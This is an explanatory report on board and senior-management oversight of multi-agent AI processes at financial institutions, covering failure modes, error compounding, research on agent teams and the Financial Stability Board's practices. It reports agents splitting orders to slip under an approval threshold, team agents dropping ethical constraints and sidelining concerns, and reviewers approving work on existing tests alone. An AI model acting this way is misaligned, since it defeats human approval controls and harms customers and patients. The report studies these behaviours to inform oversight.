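# How boards and senior managers oversee multi-agent AI processes in financial institutions

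## What a multi-agent process is and who oversees it

A multi-agent process is a business process in which two or more AI agents pass work, data or decisions to one another, with or without people in between. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a given goal. Banks, insurers and investment firms are starting to use agents for work that staff used to pass among themselves, such as investigating possible money laundering or reviewing credit applications. The firm is still responsible for the results, and at the top that responsibility falls on the board of directors and the senior managers who run the business, few of whom build software.

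### From a scoring model to an agent

Financial firms have used AI for years, often as single models that take a fixed set of facts about a customer or a payment and produce a score or a warning for a person to act on. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large regional bank whose models monitor its small-business loans and raise an alert when a borrower's cash flow weakens. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of bad loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The model only raised the alerts, and staff then spoke to the borrowers and looked for a remedy, such as a new repayment schedule. A reviewer could judge the model by comparing its alerts with the loans that failed and by counting the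 false alarms, though the report gives no figure for those.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, defines an AI agent as a system that observes its environment and acts on it, often to reach a set goal. The guide distinguishes agents from conventional programs, which follow a fixed plan, because an agent adapts its next step to what it has just found.

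Many agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word. An LLM on its own only produces text, so engineers build software around it that turns some of that text into actions. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, list the usual parts of an agent. A core holds the language model, the goal and the agent's role. A memory keeps track of the current task and earlier sessions. Tools connect the agent to databases, web search, calculators and other programs, and a planning module breaks the job into steps. The agent runs in a loop in which the model writes the next step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as text before it writes another step.

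Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" for convenience. They mean that the model produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person. They do not claim that the model's internal processes resemble human thought.

This flexibility makes agents less predictable. An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may take different steps on the same case on different days. Engineers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the model favour likelier words more strongly. Okpala and colleagues set it to 0.2, which is close to zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. An agent may also be the wrong tool for a job that hardly varies. Damle (2025), a financial risk specialist, argues in the opinion article *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* that fixed scripts often suit stable work like payroll better.

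### Orchestrators, tools and handoffs

In a standard layout for several agents, a central agent or program called the orchestrator assigns tasks to specialised agents and combines their results. Each specialised agent has its own instructions and tools. One may have access to customer records, another only to a calculator and a list of payments. As Reid and colleagues point out, the specialised agents generally have no view of the full task, so a weakness in the orchestrator affects everything they produce.

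A handoff is a point at which one agent or person passes a case to the next. The sender usually passes on text or a data file, such as a summary or a list of findings, and the receiving agent works from that. It can consult the original records only if the designers have given it the tools to do so.

Agents can also work without central coordination. Reid and colleagues describe groups of agents that discuss a shared problem, and networks in which each department's agent has its own standing task and contacts the others as needed. Departmental networks can form without anyone deciding to build a multi-agent process, because business units tend to automate their work separately and connect the results later. The board may therefore never have received a proposal for the whole network to approve.

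Firms may divide a job among agents so that each can specialise or so that one can check another's work. Okpala and colleagues cite an earlier system for structured finance in which one agent extracts information from documents and another cross-checks it between documents, such as a loan application and a bank statement. The second agent improved accuracy, in some tests to 100%, and raised computing costs, though the system remained cheaper than manual review. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that several agents voting on an answer can correct one another's mistakes. Such gains depend on the agents making different mistakes, which they may not do.

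### A hypothetical alert desk

Many countries require banks to monitor payments for signs of money laundering. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity on an account fits a suspicious pattern. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) notes that these alerts come in large volumes and that investigators have to sort them quickly under strict audit constraints. If an investigator concludes that the suspicion is justified, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes how investigators traditionally compile transactions, customer details and a written justification by hand, in a format that the regulator prescribes. The work is slow and the reports vary in quality.

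At a hypothetical bank, agents prepare these cases and staff make the decisions. The bank's alert desk receives 10,000 alerts a month. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, opens a case for each alert and sends the case through four agents in turn, then to one of 20 human analysts.

| Stage | Agent or person | Work on each alert | What goes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | Collects customer documents, past alerts and payment records | A bundle of records |
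| 2 | Analysis agent | Analyses the transactions for suspicious patterns | A list of findings |
| 3 | Drafting agent | Writes the case file and recommends a decision | A draft case file |
| 4 | Checking agent | Checks the case file for gaps and errors | A checked case file |
| 5 | Analyst | Closes the alert, sends it back or reports it | The bank's decision |

In a normal month the analysts close 9,000 alerts, send 800 back for more information and report 200 to the authorities. Each alert is counted once, under the analyst's first decision. Each analyst handles an average of 500 alerts, or 25 on each of 20 working days.

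One alert might concern a café that has made eleven cash deposits in nine days and sent most of the money abroad. The records agent retrieves the account-opening papers, a year of payments and an old alert that an analyst closed. The analysis agent finds that cash deposits have tripled since the spring and that the foreign account is new. The drafting agent writes a two-page summary of the findings and recommends reporting the activity. The checking agent confirms that the file covers everything the bank's procedure requires, and the analyst handling the alert reads it and decides whether to report. The stages always run in the same order, but each agent chooses its own steps within its stage, such as which records to retrieve.

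An analyst must approve every alert closure and every report that leaves the bank, which practitioners call having a human in the loop. But the analyst is further removed from the evidence than the loan officer who receives a single model's warning. One agent selects the records, a second produces findings from them, and a third describes those findings in the case file the analyst reads. If the café's owner has a second account that the records agent never retrieved, the file may still seem complete.

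### Systems in production and designs on paper

The Financial Stability Board describes an agentic system at a large, unnamed international bank. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day across card payments, online payments and its digital channels. In three months, its own engineers built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud in those data, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts must review and approve every proposed rule before it takes effect. The Board reports that the agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to reduce fraud losses, which were more than a fifth lower in the first six months of financial year 2026 than a year earlier. However, the case study does not separate the agent's effect from that of other changes at the bank. Because it covers a single agent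 that hands its work to people, it is good evidence that agents can do useful work in production under human approval, but weaker evidence about what happens when agents hand work to each other.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for drafting suspicious activity reports. Specialised agents plan the case, identify the type of crime, gather outside intelligence and check compliance. A privacy layer handles sensitive data, and another agent assesses the quality of the narrative as it is drafted. Human compliance teams can then concentrate on the harder analysis. The paper demonstrates the design on a range of financial crime scenarios, which shows that dividing the work this way is feasible but not how well it would perform over months of live alerts.

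In a paper dated April 2025, Okpala and colleagues, who worked at the American card company Discover Financial Services, set agents to check the work of other agents. They built two teams, which they call crews. The modelling crew does the work of a team of data scientists producing a statistical model. Its agents explore the data, choose and prepare the input variables, select, tune and train a model, evaluate it and write the documentation. The model-risk crew does the work of the bank's independent reviewers. One of its agents checks whether the documentation complies with the rules, another rebuilds the model to see whether it gives the same results, and others examine whether the method is sound and analyse the outcomes. Each crew has a judge agent, and people can intervene in both. The system is a prototype, which Okpala and colleagues ran on example datasets for card fraud, card approvals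 and portfolio credit risk. Any bank adopting the idea would have to consider how independent a review is when the reviewers and the reviewed are built in the same way.

None of the three is a multi-agent process in production with published results. The alert desk's individual tasks are less speculative. The Financial Stability Board says some medium-sized and large institutions already report using generative AI in money-laundering investigations to correlate information from several sources and write the investigative narrative.

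### How far adoption has gone

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, surveyed 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions around the world. It found that 52% had adopted agentic AI in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% past the pilot stage. Adoption was higher among the technology companies (57%) than among the traditional institutions (45%).

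The numbers are higher in the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys that the central bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's conduct regulator. It found that 86% of firms used AI of some kind, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022. Although 80% of respondents had deployed agents, only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within the next year.

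The gap between 52% and 80% probably reflects who answered and how they understood the terms more than any British lead. Only about 100 regulated firms completed the UK survey, and their answers were self-reported. "Deployed" can also cover very modest uses. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an institution that uses a few agents for simple operational tasks and keeps them away from financial accounts, customers and legal compliance. The Cambridge survey calls for similar caution because 53% of its industry respondents spend less than $100,000 a year on AI and still report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Both surveys count firms that use agents, but they don't show how many have agents that pass work to one another.

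The 2% figure matters more for directors. Firms have adopted agents quickly and say they keep them under close control, so much depends on the people who supervise them. These people often oversee software built by someone else. In the same UK survey, 凤凰网 reports, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems.

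### The board, senior management and the three lines of defence

A board of directors sets a firm's direction, decides how much risk it will take and holds its executives to account. Senior management, meaning the chief executive and the heads of the main businesses and functions, carries out those decisions through systems, budgets, staff and controls. At the hypothetical bank, directors would decide whether to let agents prepare the bank's decisions about suspected money laundering, and on what conditions, but would not read case files. Senior managers would choose the design, make sure the desk has enough analysts and deal with problems.

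Company law divides these roles differently from country to country. Britain and the United States have one-tier boards, on which executives and outside directors sit together. Germany has a two-tier system, in which a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board, which has no executive functions, appoints and oversees the managers. The Financial Stability Board uses "board" and "senior management" to mean two distinct decision-making functions, whatever the local structure. In practice, though, a one-tier board may itself set the framework for the alert desk, while a supervisory board would more often question a framework that the management board has drawn up.

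Below the board, many financial firms divide risk management into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that runs a process and owns its risks, which here means the unit in charge of the alert desk. The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions, which challenge the first line's assessment and monitor AI risks across the firm. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about the other two. How formally a firm draws these boundaries depends on its size and complexity, but the Financial Stability Board insists that those who test and audit AI systems remain separate from those who develop them, and that they have the skill and standing to challenge what they find.

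Risk appetite and risk tolerances also connect the board to the multi-agent process. Risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk that the board has decided the firm will accept in pursuit of its strategy. It may include bans on certain uses of AI, and the Financial Stability Board gives fully automated decisions in critical business areas as an example. Firms often add risk tolerances, which set boundaries for specific risks. At the alert desk, a statement of risk appetite might prohibit agents from closing alerts without an analyst's approval, and a risk tolerance might cap the number of alerts that wait more than a month for a decision.

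Management information is the set of regular reports that the board and senior managers use to judge how the firm is running. The Financial Stability Board lists business plans, risk and performance reports, records of failures and remedies, and audit reports, along with measures of AI adoption such as hours saved and uptake by staff. A monthly page on the alert desk would probably open with the totals of 9,000 alerts closed, 800 sent back and 200 reported. Those totals could stay the same for a year while the desk closed alerts that it should have reported, because they don't show whether the decisions were right.

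## Why approving each model does not approve the process

Financial firms tend to specify, test, authorise and monitor AI one model at a time. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, argue that this leaves a gap when several agents produce a result together. The three work at an AI lab within the Spanish banking group Santander, but the views are their own. A component check is a test or approval of one model or agent by itself, and it can show that the agent does its own job well. The process outcome is the whole process's effect on customers, the firm or the market, whichever part caused it. Someone has to look at the finished result to judge that outcome.

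Suppose the hypothetical bank's desk receives an alert about a building firm that has started paying a new supplier. The records agent collects everything filed under the firm's customer number, as its instructions require. The analysis agent finds the payments consistent with the firm's past spending and adds "linked accounts: none found". The drafting agent writes that the firm has no linked accounts and recommends closing the alert. The checking agent confirms that the file has an entry under every heading, and the analyst closes the case. But the firm's director has a personal account at the same bank, under a different customer number, and the supplier has been sending most of the money there.

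A tester who examined the four agents separately could reasonably pass them all. The weak point was the instruction to search by customer number, and no agent was responsible for checking whether that was enough. At each handoff, the agents also worded the result of one search a little more like a conclusion about the customer.

### Six ways in which agents fail together

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes for groups of agents that a single organisation controls. One of these, a cascading reliability failure, begins when one agent makes a mistake and the next agents accept it and build on it. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent that summarises market trends well may still misread a simple graph. A human colleague might query an odd figure, but an agent typically accepts it. At the alert desk, the records agent might read a scanned deposit slip for 10,500 as 1,050.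 The analysis agent would then see nothing unusual in the amount, and the drafting agent would write a fluent case for closing the alert.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a traceable error into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In chained workflows like the alert desk, the error passed from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which a chain of agents gave a confident forecast on a prediction-market question because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

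Inter-agent communication failures occur when one agent misunderstands correct information from another. Ordinary language is often ambiguous, and an agent may invent the missing detail instead of asking. In banking, "cleared" can mean that a payment has gone through or that an investigator has resolved a suspicion. If a records agent notes that a transfer cleared in March, a drafting agent could report that the bank has investigated it.

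Monoculture collapse can happen when agents are built on the same or similar models and therefore make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a fraud system with five agents, one each for monitoring transactions, analysing patterns, scoring risk, checking compliance and generating alerts. All five are versions of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Agents can also acquire shared blind spots like this from common data or instructions. Buying models from different suppliers may not remove these blind spots, because suppliers often train similar designs on overlapping data in similar ways.

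Conformity bias also produces false agreement, in this case because the agents influence one another. Suppose a lender asks four agents to discuss a restaurant's loan application. One asserts that a fall in revenue is seasonal, and the others, trained to be agreeable, repeat the explanation with growing confidence. The credit file then records one agent's guess as a unanimous view. Giving one agent the role of critic may help, though *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also describes a forecast in which criticism among the agents suppressed a minority view.

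Reid and colleagues use the term "deficient theory of mind" for an agent's failure to allow for what other agents know or are about to do. For example, a bank's collections agent might grant a customer a payment holiday without telling the fraud agent, which sees the payments stop, treats this as a warning sign and freezes the account. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the customer has lost access to their money because of an arrangement the bank offered.

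Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue separate targets that conflict. In the guide's example, a retailer's inventory agent tries to keep goods in stock while its cash-flow agent tries to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. When the cash-flow agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. A bank could get the same result if it gave one agent a target for new lending and another a target for low losses, and required a person to approve loans above a set size.

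The guide rates how exposed different layouts are to each failure, but its examples are invented and it does not estimate how often each failure happens. It rates exposure to cascades, miscommunication and monoculture as highest where a central orchestrator assigns the work, as at the alert desk. Conformity, poor models of other agents and conflicting motives matter more in looser networks whose agents deal with one another directly.

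### How errors add up at the alert desk

Suppose that each of the hypothetical desk's first three agents, which collect the records, analyse them and draft the file, is right on 97% of cases when it receives sound material. Suppose also that a mistake by one agent does not change the chance of a mistake by another. The chance that all three are right is then 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.913. Out of 10,000 files a month, about 873 would contain at least one fault, although each agent on its own would spoil only 300.

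The checking agent is meant to catch these files before they reach the 20 analysts, and the outcome depends heavily on how many it catches.

| Checking agent | Faulty files caught | Faulty files reaching analysts each month | Average per analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 873 | 44 |
| Makes different mistakes from the other agents | 80% | 175 | 9 |
| Shares their blind spots | 30% | 611 | 31 |

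The shared blind spots let through an extra 436 faulty files a month, and they can arise in two ways. If the checking agent runs on the same model as the drafting agent, a phrase that misleads one will probably mislead the other. If the checking agent reads only the draft, it cannot detect that a record was never retrieved, however good its model is.

An ordinary test of a single agent could easily miss the problem. Testers might plant wrong totals and missing dates in a set of files, find that the checking agent catches 80% of them, and approve it. That rate would be accurate for the planted errors, but in live work the checking agent receives errors that the other agents have made and missed, and a similar agent tends to overlook the same kinds of error. To learn the true rate, the bank would have to test the checking agent on errors that the bank's own process produces.

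The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation is simplified. It assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier fault and that the checking agent never introduces a fault into a good file. It also counts some faults that would make no difference to the analyst's decision. Finally, it assumes that the agents fail independently. If the first three agents always failed on the same cases, there would be only 300 faulty files instead of 873, but a checker built in the same way as those agents would probably miss most of them.

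### Consistent checks and an unequal result

Every fault at the alert desk begins with a mistake or an omission, but De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show that a process can produce a bad outcome even when every component passes its check on every decision. In their example, a lender assesses two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group has long credit histories, while the other has "thin files" (sparse records), which make the lender's estimates of its creditworthiness less certain.

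Each component gives an applicant a cautious score:

score = μ − λs + ε

Here μ is the component's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, s is the uncertainty of the estimate for the applicant's group, λ is how heavily the component penalises uncertainty, and ε is random error that averages zero. The component approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold, τ.

For example, suppose λ is 0.3, τ is 0.45 and there is no random error. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The first has a long history and an s of 0.30, so the score is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and the component approves the loan. The second has a thin file and an s of 0.65, so the score is 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405 and the component refuses the loan.

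The check on each component tests whether it treats applicants with the same score in the same way. Every component does, so every component passes. But the penalty has lowered scores across the thin-file group, so fewer of its members reach the threshold. If the bank also limits the difference between the two groups' approval rates, the process can exceed that limit even though every component passes its check.

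The paper then simulates the problem over time, running 200 lending components for 400 steps and repeating this 20 times with different random numbers. A shared signal about losses on the loan portfolio makes all the components steadily more averse to uncertainty. The gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component ever violates its own check. The limit chosen for the simulation was 5 percentage points, which has no legal standing. When the researchers add a monitor that tracks the overall gap and reduces the authority of the most cautious components, the gap stays at about 5.2 percentage points.

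This stylised simulation shows that the problem can occur and how it arises, but not how often it occurs at real banks or how large it would be. The paper states that the sizes will not carry over. The simulation's components are formulas, not language models. Its monitor measures the true gap immediately, whereas a bank would face delays, incomplete data about its customers' groups, and business costs from intervening.

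The example also depends less on having 200 agents than it might appear. A single model using the same formula would disadvantage the same applicants, and a component check that compared approval rates between the groups of applicants would probably have revealed it. The multi-agent system adds the common loss signal, which moves every component in the same direction at once. For a board, the example shows that a firm can check the wrong property of a component and can also fail to check the components' combined effect. Under US model-risk guidance, banks are already expected to manage risk across interacting models. The paper proposes an architecture for doing so, including an indicator of drift in the agents' joint behaviour.

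Similarly, De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that individually valid permissions may add up to a chain of actions that nobody authorised. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer files and another to send messages outside the bank. If the two can exchange text, the process can send out customer data, although the bank never gave any agent permission to do that.

Experiments with real language models give less clear-cut results on fairness. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 20 teams, each made up of three different models that discussed cases until they agreed. Twelve teams predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged the credit risk of a German bank's customers. The researchers, most of them at Visa's Featurespace Innovation Lab, then compared the teams'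 accuracy for men and women.

In one team working on the income data, the individual models had accuracy gaps between men and women of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points, and the team's gap was more than 13 points. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members. In the median comparison between a team and one of its members, discussion narrowed the gap by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled.

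These results suggest that a bank cannot predict a team's bias by averaging its members' scores, even when the models come from different suppliers. The precise numbers deserve less weight because the income tests covered only 488 people, so a two-point change in one team could be partly chance, and because a large percentage increase can start from a small gap.

### Experiments on agent teams

The most relevant studies of why teams of agents go wrong give the same job to a single agent and to a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks in which a better business result conflicted with ethical rules. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy answered a client's request. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits from lending. That scenario was based on a US enforcement case against the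 mortgage lender Countrywide Financial for discriminatory loans.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams produced better business results than a single agent but followed the model's ethical rules less closely. People who rated 74 of the consultancy proposals, without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them, gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for the single agent's. The records of the agents' exchanges suggest why. A manager agent split the job into narrow tasks, and constraints that it didn't write into a task tended to disappear. When agents raised ethical concerns, other agents didn't answer and later left them off the emails. In the software tasks, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts.

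Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, removed most of the ethics penalty in some tasks and none of it in others. The penalty fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 for the consultancy teams but did not shrink for a team building a news recommender. The researchers found no general penalty with OpenAI's models, although they did find one in a few scenarios, including the bank-lending case, when they used a grader based on OpenAI's own published rules.

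Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed up with more recent Claude models and looked for the cause. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had 400 patient records and were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. An alert desk faces a similar choice, because catching more money laundering means spending more time on innocent customers.

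Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

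A newer model may well be better by itself and still make the process worse, so a bank needs to repeat its tests of the whole process after replacing a model. Opus 4.5 had almost closed the gap on a sepsis task in the earlier study, but its successors had a large gap in a differently organised team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. A separate AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 percentage points, but it shrank to about 4 once the researchers allowed for these behaviours. The same behaviours explained part of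 the gap for the news recommender with only one model.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. This raised the teams' score on the sepsis task by 32 points. The hypothetical desk's checking agent is more like the reviewers than the safety lead, because it examines the draft but cannot reopen the search for records.

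All of these teams ran on Claude models and wrote software, and the researchers chose goals that could not be reconciled. A bank's agents may behave differently if their instructions are clearer and the stages are fixed. The experiments are strong evidence that an agent that behaves well alone can behave worse in a team, but weaker evidence of how large that effect would be at a particular bank.

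Teams of agents may also fail to correct plain factual errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,300 tasks in which agents debated an answer, including questions about company finances. Almost half the answers were wrong. The researchers analysed 3,211 of the failed debates and found a failure to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them, which is partly true by definition because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. Errors of reasoning were equally common in both, at about 35%, but agents held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

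Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three and were more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. Giving agents a tool for looking up sources helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Teams built on one model also had proportionately more recovery failures than mixed teams, which Pitre and colleagues interpreted as a sign of shared blind spots, though they did not measure those directly. For the alert desk, these results suggest that letting the checking agent retrieve records for itself would help more than adding a fifth agent to read the same draft. The debates used open models, some quite small, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest systems would fail.

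*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the system, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It also summarises a taxonomy of agent failures that researchers built from 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks. The taxonomy sorts the failures into 14 kinds, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents and poor verification of the result.

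### When several agents do better than one

Still, a single agent is not always the safer choice. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On entry-level financial analyst work, single agents succeeded an average of 34.9% of the time and teams with a central orchestrator 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work was easy to divide. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

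In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to add little, or to do harm, where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The alert desk's work is only partly sequential, since several agents could collect different records at once but nobody can draft a file before the analysis exists. A bank would therefore have to run a single agent on the same alerts to find out whether its four agents are worth having.

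In the paper's tests, teams of agents failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, and 4.4-fold under a central orchestrator. These larger figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, which the researchers inferred from the agents' logs. Where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks.

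Engineers can also use repetition to make a process more reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) accepts that better models alone will not prevent failures in multi-agent systems, and proposes redundancy and consensus instead. If three agents do the same task, each is right 97% of the time and they fail independently, the majority is wrong in about 26 cases in 10,000, compared with 300 for one agent. If they always fail on the same cases, the figure stays at 300. A firm that pays for three agents therefore has reason to vary their models, instructions and sources of evidence, and then to measure whether their errors differ.

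Component checks remain necessary because the quality of each part limits how well the whole process can perform. They also show which agent needs repair when a result is wrong. If the hypothetical bank improved each of its first three agents from 97% to 99%, the number of faulty files would fall from 873 to 297 a month. The checking agent with shared blind spots would then let through 208, not far above the 175 that the better checker lets through when the first three agents are at 97%. If the bank improved the three agents and also used the better checker, about 59 faulty files a month would reach the analysts.

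## What supervisors expect of boards and senior managers

Most of what financial supervisors have written about AI agents is guidance, and a bank that departs from it does not automatically break a rule. But laws on money laundering, discrimination and consumer protection still apply, whatever software the bank uses. In July 2025, an American student-loan lender agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case with the Massachusetts attorney general that needed no AI-specific rule, according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the US advocacy group Better Markets. The lender's AI model used the loan default rates at an applicant's college, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even if their own credit was strong. A board therefore has to know what each supervisor asks of it and what can happen if the firm falls short.

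### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices are the broadest statement of what supervisors expect. The Board published the final version on 15 October 2026, after consulting on a draft in June and July, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises it. Four of the practices cover governance across the whole firm, and eight cover managing each use of AI from the first proposal to retirement. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk.

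In the June draft, the Financial Stability Board described the practices as a "menu" and added that following them does not excuse a firm from local law. The practices may still influence supervision, because the Board coordinates the work of the national authorities that supervise the firms. In August, the law firm Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) described the draft practices as a consolidation of what major regulators were already coming to expect, and considered them likely to influence supervision. It advised firms to compare their own governance with the practices and to keep a central inventory of their AI.

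The final report keeps the same four subjects for its governance practices, which the June draft explains at length.

Under **Practice 1, strategic direction and oversight**, the board and senior management should align AI with the firm's business model, risk appetite and strategy. They should define the outcomes they want, including for risk management, and communicate them across the firm. They should also stay involved after approving the strategy, so that spending on technology and partnerships serves those outcomes. At the hypothetical alert desk, the directors might want quicker investigations without missing more suspicious activity. A report showing only how many hours the agents had saved would then omit whether more suspicious activity was being missed.

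Under the draft, the board should "curate" its management information, which implies that directors choose what they need to see as well as read what managers send. The information should let them judge whether the firm's approach still suits its strategy and whether senior management is carrying it out effectively. Directors should also revisit past decisions not to use AI, because a firm without it may be worse at detecting fraud.

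Under the draft, directors setting the risk appetite should consider how much autonomy an AI system has, how much its task matters to the firm, how it could affect customers, what the law requires, and how far it depends on particular data, technology and suppliers. They should also apply the firm's standards of conduct, which influence how much explanation, human oversight and redress customers should get. The board and senior management should provide the money, skills and technology for this work, and check periodically that these are still enough.

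Under **Practice 2, governance and accountability**, the firm should define who does what. The firm can build on the three lines of defence and organise AI work centrally, leave it to business units, or combine the two. A central team applies the same standards everywhere, while business units have more freedom and know their own work better. The draft also calls for regular contact between business owners, risk managers, technologists, lawyers and compliance officers, and for consistent methods of assessing and reporting AI risk.

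This coordination matters more when agents pass work between departments. If the hypothetical bank's technology department ran the records agent and its compliance department ran the other three, each could manage its own part properly while neither checked the handoff. One global bank in the draft's case studies, large enough that its failure could threaten the financial system, found that decentralised development had limits. It set up a central AI group that reports to the chief executive, coordinates deployment and applies common risk, security and compliance standards. The case study doesn't include figures on whether this reduced errors or incidents.

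Under **Practice 3, incorporating AI into risk management**, firms should include AI in their existing risk frameworks and add new policies where those frameworks fall short. Low-risk uses can go through a streamlined process. Riskier uses need stricter controls, which may include approval in stages, from a controlled experiment to a pilot and then full deployment.

The firm also keeps a record of each AI use. The draft's suggested contents include:

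- the underlying models and the reason for choosing them
- approved and prohibited applications
- the people accountable for the use
- data sources, assumptions and known limitations
- test results and the findings of continuing monitoring
- dependencies on other AI uses, models, systems and suppliers.

For agents, the record may also include each version of their instructions, their model settings and logs of their reasoning text. If a supplier controls these, the firm should use its contract to get timely information.

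The draft generally makes the "use case" the unit of record, which helps with multi-agent processes. The hypothetical bank could register the alert desk as one use case and list its four agents within it. An entry under dependencies would show whether the checking agent runs on the same model as the drafting agent.

Some banks also keep records for individual agents that they reuse in several processes. In the more mature banks, this has become a form of certification, and reviewers approve an agent for use within defined boundaries. Certification saves repeated work, but it still checks only one component, and a certified records agent could still miss the personal account of the building firm's director.

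Under **Practice 4, organisational adaptability**, firms should change their oversight as the technology and their experience of it change. They should train staff at every level, encourage them to question AI output and raise concerns early, and follow developments outside the firm. They should also review their controls after anomalies and near misses. According to the draft, ordinary post-incident reviews may not find the underlying cause of an AI failure, such as a social bias in the training data. If an analyst at the alert desk happened to find a second account that the file had missed, the bank would need to correct that file and find out how many earlier files came from the same type of search.

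### What changed between June and October

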